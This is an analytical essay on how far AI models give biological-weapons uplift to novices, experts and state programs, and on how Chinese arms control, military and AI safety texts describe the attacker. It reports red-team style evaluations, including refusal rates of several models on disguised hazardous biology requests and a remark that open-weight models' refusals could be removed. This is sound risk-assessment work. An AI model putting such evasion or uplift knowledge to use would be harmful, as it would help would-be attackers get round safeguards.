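Specialists did not expect this result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the Cambridge results. The median forecast was a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the basics are. "Superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction but usually no biology background, came closest, at 8% and 16%. After learning the results, forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the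 trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

### Trained biologists

Someone who already knows biology can ask a model better questions and throw out its bad answers. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason AI seems to speed up professional research while doing little for the novices in their study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than complete beginners.

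Anthropic has run some of the few controlled tests. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or biodefence, wrote a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible errors, any one of which would ruin the work. Twelve people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, and ten who used the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet, but even the best protocol contained two errors. Working without a biologist, the model averaged 4.0, so the doctorate seems to have added very little on this task.

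Anthropic also gave ten biologists 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological attack with the model. The graders found no plan that was both much improved by AI and likely to succeed. Genuine specialists, by contrast, could consistently come up with largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the model was "a powerful force-multiplier of existing capabilities". If that is right, the model helps a competent team a lot but does almost nothing for a person who starts with almost no capability.

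In Anthropic's own testing, however, several experts thought Mythos Preview helped most where the user knew least. One of them suspected this was an illusion, since people are bad at spotting mistakes outside their own field. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 later noticed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. Both observations can be true, because a beginner may learn more from the model while an expert is still more likely to end up with something that works.

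AI may also make rare specialists less necessary, which would weaken one of the advantages a government has over a well-funded cult. In a defensive exercise with Mythos 5.1, five teams, each combining PhD-level biology with expertise in using AI, planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from that of the generalists. However, five teams is a tiny sample, and no team worked without AI. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.1 could not replace such specialists, noted that the human evaluations behind that decision may have involved fewer than ten experts.

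All these tests ended with a written document. No published trial seems to have compared trained biologists with and without AI in the laboratory, where the result would matter most.

### Biological design tools

Besides chatbots, biologists use biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, that predict what a molecule will do or propose new ones. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, advised on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which treats these tools as a source of risk separate from chatbots. The report cites an experiment in which researchers used such a model to generate the genome of a significantly modified virus, though the virus infects only bacteria.

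Biological AI tools are much less restricted than the leading chatbots. One survey cited by Bengio and colleagues found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Another rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source.

Design tools long required training to use, so experts were the most likely to benefit. AI agents are changing that because they can operate other software on their own. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents let a wider range of people use these tools and also "raise the ceiling" for experts by letting them try far more designs. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on a sequence design problem that 57 leading people in the field had also attempted. The model's average score ranked in the top quarter of the group, but it did not beat the best person.

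I expect trained teams with laboratories to gain more from this, at least for now. Many AI designs fail when someone makes them, so the user has to test a number of candidates and learn from the results. A government institute can do that as routine work. A novice with a hundred promising designs would still face the same problem as the participants in Cambridge with each one.

### State programs

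None of the people in these trials worked under conditions like those of a state program. They worked for hours or weeks, mostly alone, while a government can employ a team of specialists for years. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with moderate or high skill because they were interested in low-skilled attackers.

Anthropic has come closest to addressing this question, but it used state programs as a benchmark. Under an earlier version of its policy, it asked whether a model could help biologists who had just finished their PhDs approach the capabilities of "a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team". The April 2026 tests had a similar target. Such tests can measure how far AI helps other people catch up with a state program, but not how much it would help the program itself. Anthropic acknowledged that it was uncertain how much the model might speed up weapons work by people who already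 have the expertise.

Anthropic's other statements are more judgements than measurements. In February 2026 it said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's thesis at Tsinghua University in Beijing, James Zhang (2026) quotes this statement and argues that evaluations too often leave the assumed attacker unstated. Anthropic's later judgement about Mythos 5 without safeguards concerned well-resourced attackers, which could mean a government or a rich cult. Anthropic also said that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor abilities they could not find elsewhere, a description that could apply to almost anybody.

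There are practical reasons for this gap. Bengio and colleagues explain that a realistic study of weapons development could break national security law or even the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers use harmless substitute tasks. Data on how states use AI is often classified, so governments may know much more than they have published. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence of real-world uplift mixed, and say it is still debated whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or mainly enables novices. They wrote before the results of the Cambridge trial came out, but those results would hardly have settled the debate, since it also concerns experts.

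Without data, one can only speculate about what a state would want from AI. Besides speeding up its scientists' work, AI might let a government get by with fewer of them. That might matter most, since Cross and Carus doubt that intelligence agencies can detect small programs. All of this assumes that the government wants a biological weapon.

### Ability and motive

CNAS built its 2024 assessment around that question of motive. States have the skill, money and secrecy to make biological weapons, but the weapons are so unwieldy that CNAS considered a large-scale state attack unlikely in the near term. Terrorists, cults and lone actors have tried more often in recent decades and mostly failed because the biology is difficult. AI can supply some of the knowledge they lacked, but it does little to make governments want weapons they have no use for. CNAS therefore considered help for non-state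 actors the most pressing AI-related danger, though it judged the help available in 2024 to be marginal.

The argument assumes that a lack of knowledge is what stopped them. CNAS itself said that experts disagree about this. Those who are less worried think that making, storing and spreading a biological weapon is much harder than most people realise. Those who are more worried point to experiments in which scientists built viruses from commercially available materials. The Cambridge trial gives some support to the less worried view, since its participants had access to expert-level advice and still mostly failed.

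Counting past attempts may also mislead. A terrorist plot usually becomes public when it fails or when people fall ill, but a state program can stay secret for decades, as the Soviet one did. Even if a government never orders an attack, its laboratories can cause deaths through accidents or theft, which deterrence does not prevent. This happened in the Sverdlovsk leak and, if the official account is right, with the 2001 letters.

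The reassuring half of the argument would fail if AI made biological weapons precise enough for states to want them. CNAS itself raised this speculative scenario, and progress in design tools since 2024 has made it harder to dismiss.

### A worked example

A simple formula helps to show what the disagreement is about:

expected harm = number of actors × chance of an attempt × chance of success × harm if it succeeds

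All the numbers in the table below are invented to show how the formula behaves and should not be quoted as estimates.

| Invented case | Actors | Chance each attempts an attack in a year | Chance of success | Deaths if it succeeds | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices without AI | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| State programs without AI | 5 | 0.1% | 50% | 100,000 | 250 |
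| Novices, AI triples their success | 1,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 1,000 | 30 |
| Novices, AI triples their success and gives them a far deadlier weapon | 1,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| State programs, AI makes the weapon more precise | 5 | 1% | 50% | 50,000 | 1,250 |

In the first two rows, the five state programs are the larger risk even though they attack very rarely. Novices would have to succeed 25 times as often to pose the same risk. In Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis, the plausible upper limit was about 2.4 times as often for completing all three core tasks. That increase would raise the novices' total from 10 deaths to 24, though later models may well help more.

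A big change in the severity of a novice attack matters much more than a modest change in how often one succeeds. If AI let novices make a pathogen that spreads from person to person, novices would be a much larger risk than state programs. People who worry most about novices usually have a pandemic in mind, while those who worry least are often thinking of something like the 1984 salad bar poisonings in Oregon, so the two groups could agree on every trial result and still disagree about the risk.

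A state program's chance of success starts at 50% here, so it can at most double. The chance that a state attempts an attack can grow much more. In the last row, a more precise weapon kills half as many people per attack, but governments are ten times as likely to use it, so expected deaths rise fivefold. Deterrence lowers the chance of an attempt. If that chance fell from 0.1% to 0.004%, the original state programs would be no more dangerous than the original novices.

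The example also shows the difference between the size of a risk and how much AI adds to it. Suppose AI tripled the novices' success rate but raised the states' only from 50% to 60%. The novices' ability would increase far more in relative terms, but expected deaths would rise by 20 from novices and by 50 from states. A developer that looked only at uplift would worry about the novices.

Forecasters have estimated only the total risk, without separating novices from state programs. Before Parry and colleagues' forecasters learned the Cambridge results, their median estimate was a 0.3% chance that in 2028 humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among those who answered again afterwards, the median was 0.2%. The forecasters' median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when they considered a hypothetical future trial in which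 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without.

A fivefold improvement in novices' laboratory success only slightly more than doubled the forecast. If the whole improvement carried over into real attacks and nothing else changed, novices would account for about a third of the original risk, and accidents, trained attackers and governments would account for the rest. If only part of the improvement carried over, the novices' share would be larger.

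## How do Chinese arms control and military texts describe the biological threat?

Chinese officials name different attackers depending on the kind of text. In treaty documents and laws they write about bioterrorism and seldom accuse a particular government. The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, warns about foreign organisations that collect Chinese genetic data. Military authors write most openly about the United States, but in a leading strategy textbook even they ranked terrorists and rogue actors as the greatest biological threat.

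### Unit 731

During the invasion and occupation of China, the Japanese army's Unit 731, under the surgeon Shiro Ishii, experimented on people and spread disease among Chinese civilians. *Chinese Expectations for Biotechnology and Cognitive Enhancement in Future Warfare* (Wortzel, 2022) reports that plague killed more than 10,000 people in places such as Changde and Ningbo. The attacks had no significant effect on the battlefield.

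In 1946 the US government gave Ishii immunity in exchange for information about Japan's biological warfare programs. Wortzel, a retired US Army colonel who served twice as a military attaché in China, reports that Chinese propaganda and political education still present this deal as proof that the United States intends to use biological weapons. The deal shows that American officials wanted Ishii's results badly enough to give up prosecuting him, but it doesn't prove an intent to use such weapons. The United States had an offensive program at the time, but ended it in 1969.

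Even so, the episode helps explain why many Chinese readers would naturally fear a state program. The attacker they learn about at school was an army, and the American government protected that army's chief scientist. Wortzel thinks this history is one reason some people in China see American biodefence research as preparation for war. The best-known Western cases, by contrast, involve a cult and a set of anthrax letters.

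### The 2025 white paper

In November 2025 China published its first arms control white paper in twenty years, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, written by the State Council Information Office. In the first chapter, the government accuses "a certain country" of seeking absolute strategic superiority, withdrawing from arms control agreements and stationing missiles in the Asia-Pacific. The phrase recurs in the passages on missile defence and cyberattacks. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, counts six uses and argues from the context that it can only mean the United States. China's earlier arms control white papers, from 1995 and 2005, made no such direct accusations.

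The biosecurity section contains nothing like this. The government warns there that new biotechnologies "face greater risks of misuse and abuse", but does not specify who might misuse them. The only attackers it mentions are terrorists, when it says that China "resolutely combats bioterrorism". In a later chapter, it adds that scientific progress has led to a "more multifaceted risk of non-State actors acquiring WMD" (weapons of mass destruction). Most of this could also appear in a Western government's account of the threat.

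The biosecurity section does not mention artificial intelligence either. The white paper treats AI mainly as a military technology, with drone swarms among its examples, and mentions it alongside dual-use chemicals but not alongside pathogens.

The government also leaves Unit 731 out of the biosecurity section, although it opens the white paper by marking 80 years since the victory over Japan. It discusses Japan's chemical weapons at length, citing 1,791 documented uses and more than 200,000 casualties. The reason is probably legal. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires Japan to destroy the chemical weapons it abandoned in China, and Beijing complains that Japan has missed four deadlines. The BWC contains no equivalent duty.

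Beijing still seems to worry about state programs, even if the biosecurity section might suggest otherwise. Wortzel quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson who asked in 2021 why the United States was building so many "biolabs around the globe", and other Chinese officials have made similar accusations. The white paper's main remedy, a binding protocol to verify compliance with the BWC, also makes most sense if the suspected violators are governments, because it would do little to stop a lone terrorist.

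The intended audience may explain the restraint. Mokry points out that Chinese white papers are often written for foreign readers, and thinks this one deliberately appeals to developing countries. The government uses the biosecurity section to present China as a leader, listing its vaccine donations and training courses, and an accusation against Washington might have distracted from that. But the government did accuse Washington over missiles and cyberattacks, so this is only a partial explanation.

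### What China tells other BWC members

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs takes a similar position in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), its official summary of China's record under the treaty. The summary names no hostile state and mentions bioterrorism as something Chinese law is meant to prevent. China joined the BWC in 1984 and, according to the ministry, has submitted confidence-building measures every year since 1989. These are yearly declarations members are asked to make about their laboratories, disease outbreaks and biological defence programs. In December 2001, soon after the anthrax letters in the United States, China made it a crime against public security to illegally produce, trade, transport, store or release infectious pathogens.

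China's proposals to other members address several dangers. It has submitted a working paper in favour of verification, which would mainly constrain governments. It has also promoted a code of conduct for biologists, and in 2021 Chinese scientists and foreign colleagues agreed on the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, which set out principles for responsible research. The guidelines are aimed at people who already have training and a laboratory, so they could matter for someone like Bruce Ivins but hardly for a novice.

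In 2016 China and Pakistan proposed a system that would combine export controls with international cooperation in biology. China's complaint here is about trade as much as weapons. In the white paper, it accuses a handful of countries of using nonproliferation as an excuse to keep technology from developing countries. A buyer may see a ban on selling laboratory equipment as an attempt to hold back a competitor, even if the seller sees it as a safeguard.

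The ministry also lists China's first joint statement with Russia on strengthening the BWC, issued in 2021, and a 2022 statement by members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security group. It praises both as defences of multilateralism and does not discuss any accusation against another country, even though the dispute over American laboratories has become bitter.

### The Biosecurity Law

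China's Biosecurity Law, which took effect in April 2021, has a chapter on bioterrorism and biological weapons. The official English version, China Daily's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), forbids anyone to develop, make, acquire, store, possess or use biological weapons, or to help others get them. This text predates an amendment that lawmakers made in April 2024, according to NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*.

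The definition of a biological weapon closely follows the BWC. China Daily's text defines bioterrorism more narrowly, as the intentional use of pathogens or toxins to endanger people, animals or plants and cause social panic to achieve a "certain political purpose". The Rajneesh group's attack would probably count because the group wanted to swing a local election, but an attack by a lone actor with a private grudge might not. The general ban on biological weapons would still apply to the lone actor.

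Other parts of the law restrict individuals much more directly. According to China Daily's text of these articles, no individual may set up a laboratory for pathogens, experiment on them, or buy or hold the equipment and biological materials on the government's control lists. Offenders face fines of up to a million yuan, or about $150,000. Laboratories must guard against theft, and directors of high-level laboratories must approve everyone who enters. These rules may be meant to prevent accidents as much as attacks, but they would hinder a novice working at home and might catch a dangerous insider.

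The law offers less protection against a state program run by China itself. It leaves biosecurity in the armed forces to the Central Military Commission, which commands them, and requires only that the commission follow the law's principles. Separate military rules are not evidence of a weapons program, and California's SB 53 has a comparable exemption for the US federal government.

The only reference to an enemy state is in Article 65, which does not name the state. It requires the government to investigate biological weapons left in China by past wars and to build facilities to dispose of them safely. Given the history, these must be mainly Japanese weapons.

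Foreigners appear much more often in the articles on genetic material. Under the law, the state has sovereignty over China's human genetic resources, which include tissue, cells and the data from them. Chinese institutions need approval for much of their work with this material, but foreign organisations and individuals may not collect or store it in China, or supply it abroad. The range of fines for breaking this rule is twice as high for them as for Chinese offenders.

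Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing's Asymmetric Securitization of Genomic Data* traces the current system of these restrictions to regulations of 2019, which already barred foreign organisations from collecting the material. The regulations followed the scandal over a Chinese scientist who had created gene-edited babies, and were not introduced as a defence against weapons.

### The Ministry of State Security

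The Ministry of State Security has since linked foreign collection of genetic data to war. On 30 October 2023 it warned that "genetic weapons" could have devastating consequences and would be easier to conceal than traditional biological and chemical weapons, according to Global Times' *China's security authorities caution over biosecurity* (2023). The ministry alleged that some countries had already "armed" themselves with such weapons and that genetic differences could be used to kill people of a chosen race. Bela's South China Morning Post article *China's top spy agency warns of 'gene weapons'* notes that the ministry offered no details and that no Chinese state body had publicly mentioned such a threat before.

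The ministry's example does not support the allegation. The ministry described a foreign nongovernmental organisation that had recruited Chinese volunteers to record where different species live. Such data might be sensitive for other reasons, but it would not help anyone make a weapon against an ethnic group.

It is doubtful that anyone could make an ethnic weapon. Human populations overlap heavily in their genes, so a disease designed for one group would probably miss many of its members and infect many outsiders. Some of the researchers in Bela's article think that cheap sequencing, large genetic databases and AI may eventually make such a weapon possible, while others dismiss it as science fiction. Chinese military experts also disagree, and the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Military Biotech Frontier* mentions some who consider the idea mistaken.

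The ministry's later warnings mostly concern other harms. In November 2025 it accused foreign intelligence agencies of stealing genetic data on soybeans, corn and rice, which it called a threat to food security, according to The Cattle Site's *China warns of foreign plot to steal crop genetics* (2025). More recently it said that overseas organisations had used tourism, scientific research and medical testing as cover to collect blood samples. Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity* (2026) reports this warning and a 2025 case in which a smuggling ring exported more than 100,000 blood samples from pregnant women. The ring made over 30 million yuan, so its motive may simply have been money.

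The ministry's warnings should also be read as part of a publicity campaign. Jamestown Foundation's *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness* counts 269 posts on the ministry's WeChat account in 2025, on threats that included smart televisions and card games with "problematic maps". An agency that publishes several warnings a week has reason to make each one sound alarming. The posts are good evidence of what the ministry wants the public to fear, but they don't reliably show what foreign governments are doing.

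American officials have similar worries about China. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned in a fact sheet (NCSC, 2021) that Chinese companies were gaining access to Americans' health data through investments and research partnerships. It cited BGI, a Chinese genomics company that had bought an American sequencing firm. In 2023, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to three BGI subsidiaries, partly because it saw a significant risk that their genetic data would reach China's military. Neither government has publicly shown that the other has used such data to make a weapon.

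The suspects in the Chinese warnings are often charities, researchers or companies, but the ministry treats them as a danger because of what a foreign government could do with the data they collect. They therefore don't fit easily as either state programs or lone actors.

### Biology as a field of war

Chinese military authors have written about biotechnology as a future form of warfare since at least 2005. Guo Jiwei, a physician at a military hospital, predicted that armies would use it to disable enemies in a nonlethal, reversible way, which Guo called "merciful". In 2015 He Fuchu, then president of the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, wrote that biotechnology was becoming a "strategic commanding height", a position that gives an advantage over rivals. Biberman's *US-China Rivalry in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* links this article to the creation of a biotechnology office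 at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

Western analysts pay most attention to *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook for senior officers. Wortzel considers it the most authoritative explanation available of China's military strategy. Biberman found no mention of biotechnology in the 2013 edition, but the 2017 edition had a section on biology as a "domain of military struggle". The difference may partly reflect a change of authors, since the Academy of Military Science wrote the 2013 edition and the National Defense University wrote the 2017 and 2020 editions.

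The most quoted passage lists ways biology could threaten a country, including new biological weapons, bioterrorism, large epidemics, the genetic modification of food, and "specific ethnic genetic attacks". *Weaponizing Biotech*, a 2019 Defense One article by Elsa Kania and Wilson Vorndick, introduced that last phrase to many English-speaking readers. Wortzel compared the 2017 and 2020 editions and found no substantive difference on these subjects, so the 2020 edition is not evidence of growing interest.

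In Wortzel's translation, the textbook says that developed countries, "especially the United States", have taken steps to occupy the commanding heights of military conflict in biology. It also says the United States might be willing to use biological weapons because it is the only country to have used nuclear ones. Yet it describes bioterrorism, or the use of biological weapons by rogue actors, as the greatest threat. "Rogue actors" could include small hostile states as well as private groups, but the term would be an odd way to describe the United States.

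An earlier group of Chinese military doctors, microbiologists and strategists, whose findings appeared in 2008, was more specific about terrorists and thought the main threat came from Uighur and other Muslim groups. It rated a bioterrorist attack on China as less likely than a natural epidemic or a major war. Wortzel does not describe any biological plot by the Muslim groups, and the focus on them may reflect Beijing's fear of separatism more than any biological threat they posed.

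Individual officers have made much stronger claims. Zhang Shibo, a retired general and former president of the National Defense University, wrote in a 2017 book that genetically engineered weapons targeting a particular race or ethnic group would be the most effective kind. Zhang claimed that laboratories at the American companies Monsanto and DuPont were isolating the genes of different groups. Du Chao, a former colonel who taught at an army academy, argued in 2015 that China needed defences against American biological weapons and alleged that US researchers were developing a genetically modified bedbug.

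Wortzel thinks the military's study groups are more measured than authors like these, and notes that Xi Jinping did not promote Zhang or Du after reorganising the armed forces in 2016. He Fuchu, however, was promoted to vice president of the Academy of Military Science. His article was about biotechnology's general importance to future war, so we can infer little from his promotion about whether China's leaders want biological weapons.

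### A warning, or a sign of interest?

The textbook's passage on ethnic attacks is part of a list of dangers to national security that also includes bioterrorism, so it is a warning to officers, not a recommendation. Some American readers have nevertheless treated the textbook as an admission of intent. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2020) described the 2017 edition as the point where theory became "doctrine", and concluded that China was evidently eager to break its promises under the BWC.

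Wortzel makes a more careful case for suspicion. In his experience, Chinese officers who praise the achievements of a powerful foreign military are implicitly asking for the same capability. The textbook ends its discussion of biology by explaining why China should seize the commanding heights itself, and it does not distinguish between offence and defence. Wortzel also points to the textbook's comparison with "two bombs and one satellite", the program that gave China nuclear weapons, but by his own account that comparison appears in the section on artificial intelligence, and he extends it to biology.

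Seizing the commanding heights could mean biological weapons, but also better vaccines, faster detection of outbreaks or healthier soldiers. An automated system produced the English translation of the 2020 edition, the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words*, so arguments that depend on the exact wording have to be checked against the Chinese original.

Some evidence also supports the defensive reading. China's government maintains that it observes the BWC, and Wortzel found no published discussion of Chinese forces using biological weapons. He counts 25 or 26 Chinese brigades for defence against chemical, biological and radiological attack, compared with two in the active US Army, and sees this as a sign of genuine fear. But China would want these brigades for chemical or nuclear war anyway, and an army that planned to use biological weapons would also need protection, so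 the brigades are weak evidence that China fears a biological attack.

The Chinese passages should be judged by the same standard as similar American statements. In 2016 the US intelligence community listed gene editing among the technologies that could produce new weapons of mass destruction, and few Western readers would take that as evidence of an American weapons program. The Chinese passages should not be taken as evidence of a Chinese program either, unless other evidence shows that someone has acted on them.

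Biberman examined the public evidence on whether China's biotechnology is purely peaceful, also serves defence, or serves offence as well. She found that China had acquired capabilities that could be used for any of these purposes, but that the evidence was inadequate to establish the full scope of its intentions. The strongest evidence of an offensive purpose was a witness's claim to the US Senate about virus research in Wuhan, and she thought even that did not show an intention to make weapons.

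The military texts are therefore good evidence that senior Chinese officers study biology as a field of conflict and regard the United States as a rival in it. They do not show that China's leaders have approved a program, which is the central condition in the State Department's definition, or that anyone has built a weapon or planned to use one. The texts do not mention Chinese weapons, but this does not show that there are none, because a government with a secret program would be unlikely to describe it in a textbook sold in military bookshops.

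Even if the warnings are sincere, they could lead to a Chinese biological weapons program. Chinese leaders who believed what Zhang and Du have written about American laboratories might decide that China needed its own biological weapons as a deterrent. Exaggerated claims about American research similarly helped Soviet biologists win money for their own program.

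## Whom do Chinese AI safety texts guard against?

Chinese texts on AI safety mostly describe the biological attacker as a terrorist, a criminal or someone without expert training. They rarely mention governments as possible users of biological weapons. In this respect they resemble Western frontier frameworks much more than Chinese military writing on biology. However, the main official text is not binding, and Chinese developers seem to have published few biological test results for their newest models.

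### From non-experts to terrorists

The official text comes from TC260, a national committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) warned that AI could greatly reduce the ability "non-experts" need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The same concern about novices appears throughout the Western frameworks.

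Missiles are an odd item to include, because a chatbot's help is unlikely to be enough for a beginner to build one. The warning appears under the heading of dual-use items and technologies, so the list probably comes from export controls rather than from a study of how AI could help an amateur biologist.

Version 1.0 does not mention a government that might use AI to make a pathogen, but it does present governments as a source of other harms. TC260 complained that "certain countries" might use export restrictions to disrupt the global AI supply chain. It also warned of "cognitive warfare", in which someone uses AI to spread fake news and interfere in another country's internal affairs.

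TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, which describes more fully how an attack might happen. Jiang (2025) quotes the passage in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a China Daily article. AI models learn from broad collections of text that may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems can also look up outside documents while they answer (retrieval-augmented generation). TC260 feared that "extremists or terrorists" could exploit these abilities to acquire know-how and even to make and use a weapon, which would undermine existing controls and make every region less safe.

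Version 1.0 described attackers by the skills they lack, while this passage describes them by their motives. Neither description fits a state program, which employs experts and acts for a government.

Both versions tell developers to keep sensitive material about these weapons out of training data. This addresses only part of the problem TC260 describes. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that filtering limits what a model knows but does not stop it from using dangerous information supplied by a retrieval tool. Version 1.0 also asked for limits on features that people might abuse and better ways to trace what AI systems are ultimately used for, to prevent people from using them to manufacture weapons of mass destruction.

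The second version covers open-weight models, which many Chinese developers release, in more detail. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describe it as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these models' risks. TC260 warned that such models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but its only technical remedy was to strengthen assessments of how flaws spread from one model to another, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

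### A technical document

Neither version is law. The official announcement calls version 2.0 a "technical document" of the committee, in the translation from Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The framework contains no binding rules, so a developer does not break one by training a model on weapons literature.

Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary AI risk guidance from the US standards agency NIST, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and by October some of those on labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI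 Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European standards project in China, lists five grades, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

None of these standards is specifically about weapons. A rule on weapons knowledge would most likely appear in a national standard on training data that China finalised in April 2025. Researchers at Georgetown University translated the draft, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, but had not found a public copy of the full final text when they published their translation. Outsiders therefore could not easily check whether TC260's advice about biological data had become a requirement.

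Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. Tse and colleagues cite its advice that developers and open-source communities should disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for preventing misuse.

Sheehan and Singer think TC260 wrote the framework mainly for a domestic audience, because the first version led to Chinese standards and the second came out at a Chinese cybersecurity event, a week before a UN meeting that would have been a better stage for diplomacy. The committee also published an official English translation, and the framework refers to China's global governance initiative, so the warning about terrorists could simply be diplomacy. But experts from Chinese laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, helped write the framework, which makes it more likely that the warning reflects a real concern among Chinese specialists.

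### Four attackers from a British study

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, has described the attacker in much more detail. In 2025 it published a framework for frontier AI with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework sets "red lines", which are outcomes nobody should accept, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. It also places models in green, yellow and red zones. Under the framework, developers can release a green-zone model with routine monitoring, but a yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. They should stop developing or releasing a red-zone model.

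The two organisations published version 2.0 in July 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, its safeguards for the yellow zone include checking users' identities, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy it.

Shanghai AI Lab's technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the first version. It took its four types of biological attacker from Rose and colleagues' *The near-term impact of AI on biological misuse* (2024), published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The last two columns in the table show how much experts expected each type to gain from a model with expert scientific knowledge and from one that can solve problems in laboratory work. These are hypotheses that the laboratory did not test on people.

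| Type of attacker | Skill and size | Facilities | Gain from scientific knowledge | Gain from laboratory troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately capable group | Hundreds of researchers with PhD-level ability | Research institute or biotechnology company | Considerable | Moderate |
| Somewhat capable group | Tens of researchers with PhD-level ability in narrow fields | Perhaps a university laboratory | Considerable | Significant |
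| Highly skilled individual | One person with postdoctoral expertise | Limited | Considerable | Significant |
| Novice | Less than undergraduate knowledge of biology | Basic equipment at home | Moderate | Significant |

The list does not include state programs, and the laboratory describes its subject as "malicious individuals or groups". But the moderately capable group is much larger than any non-state biological program on record. It would also be larger than the typical state program of the past century, since most of those that Cross and Carus counted had fewer than 100 staff. No group on the list matches a program like the Soviet one, because even the largest has neither world-class scientists nor the best facilities.

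The laboratory also gave pathogens that target particular populations as an example of what AI might help an attacker design. Unlike the Ministry of State Security in its warning about genetic weapons, the laboratory did not blame any government or claim that anyone could make such a pathogen.

The list came from Britain, so it is weaker evidence of a distinctively Chinese view. The laboratory also ran its biological tests with software from the UK AI Security Institute. Chinese and Western researchers may describe the same attackers partly because they read the same studies. However, TC260 warned about non-experts in 2024, before the Shanghai report came out.

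### What the Shanghai tests found

The laboratory tested 18 models available by July 2025, eight from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba and ten from Western developers. It used automated tests and acknowledged that trials with people would have measured the danger more directly.

Two of the tests concern laboratory work. In BioLP-Bench, a model has to find a planted mistake that would make a laboratory procedure fail. Human experts found 38.4% of these mistakes, OpenAI's o4-mini found 45.1%, and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's QwQ-32b, found 21.6%. In ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about experiments that have gone wrong, DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9%, the highest of any model and just below the experts' 79%.

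The laboratory proposed a yellow line at the experts' average error rate on the two tests, 41.3%. None of the models had an error rate that low. The closest was o4-mini, with an average of about 45%, and DeepSeek-R1's was about 51%.

The models did better on a test of hazardous knowledge, where all of them beat the human score of 60.5%. But that score comes from only two experts, and even a small model that can run on a home computer scored above 70%. Because every model passes, the test no longer helps to tell dangerous models from harmless ones.

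The differences between developers are much clearer in the refusals. The laboratory gave each model 600 requests for help with biological hazards, many disguised as ordinary scientific questions.

| Model | Developer | Disguised requests refused | Openly dangerous questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | Anthropic | 95.6% | 89.9% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 74.8% | 100% |
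| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 64.6% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 50.4% | 84.5% |
| Qwen-3-32b, with reasoning | Alibaba | 19.0% | 35.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Mistral | 18.0% | 66.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 12.8% | 54.9% |

Eight of the ten Western models refused much more than half of the disguised requests, and no Chinese model did. But nationality doesn't fully explain the gap. The French company Mistral did about as badly as Alibaba, and on a separate set of openly dangerous questions, DeepSeek-R1 refused twice as often as Google's model. All eight Chinese models were also open-weight, so an attacker with some technical skill could probably have removed their refusals.

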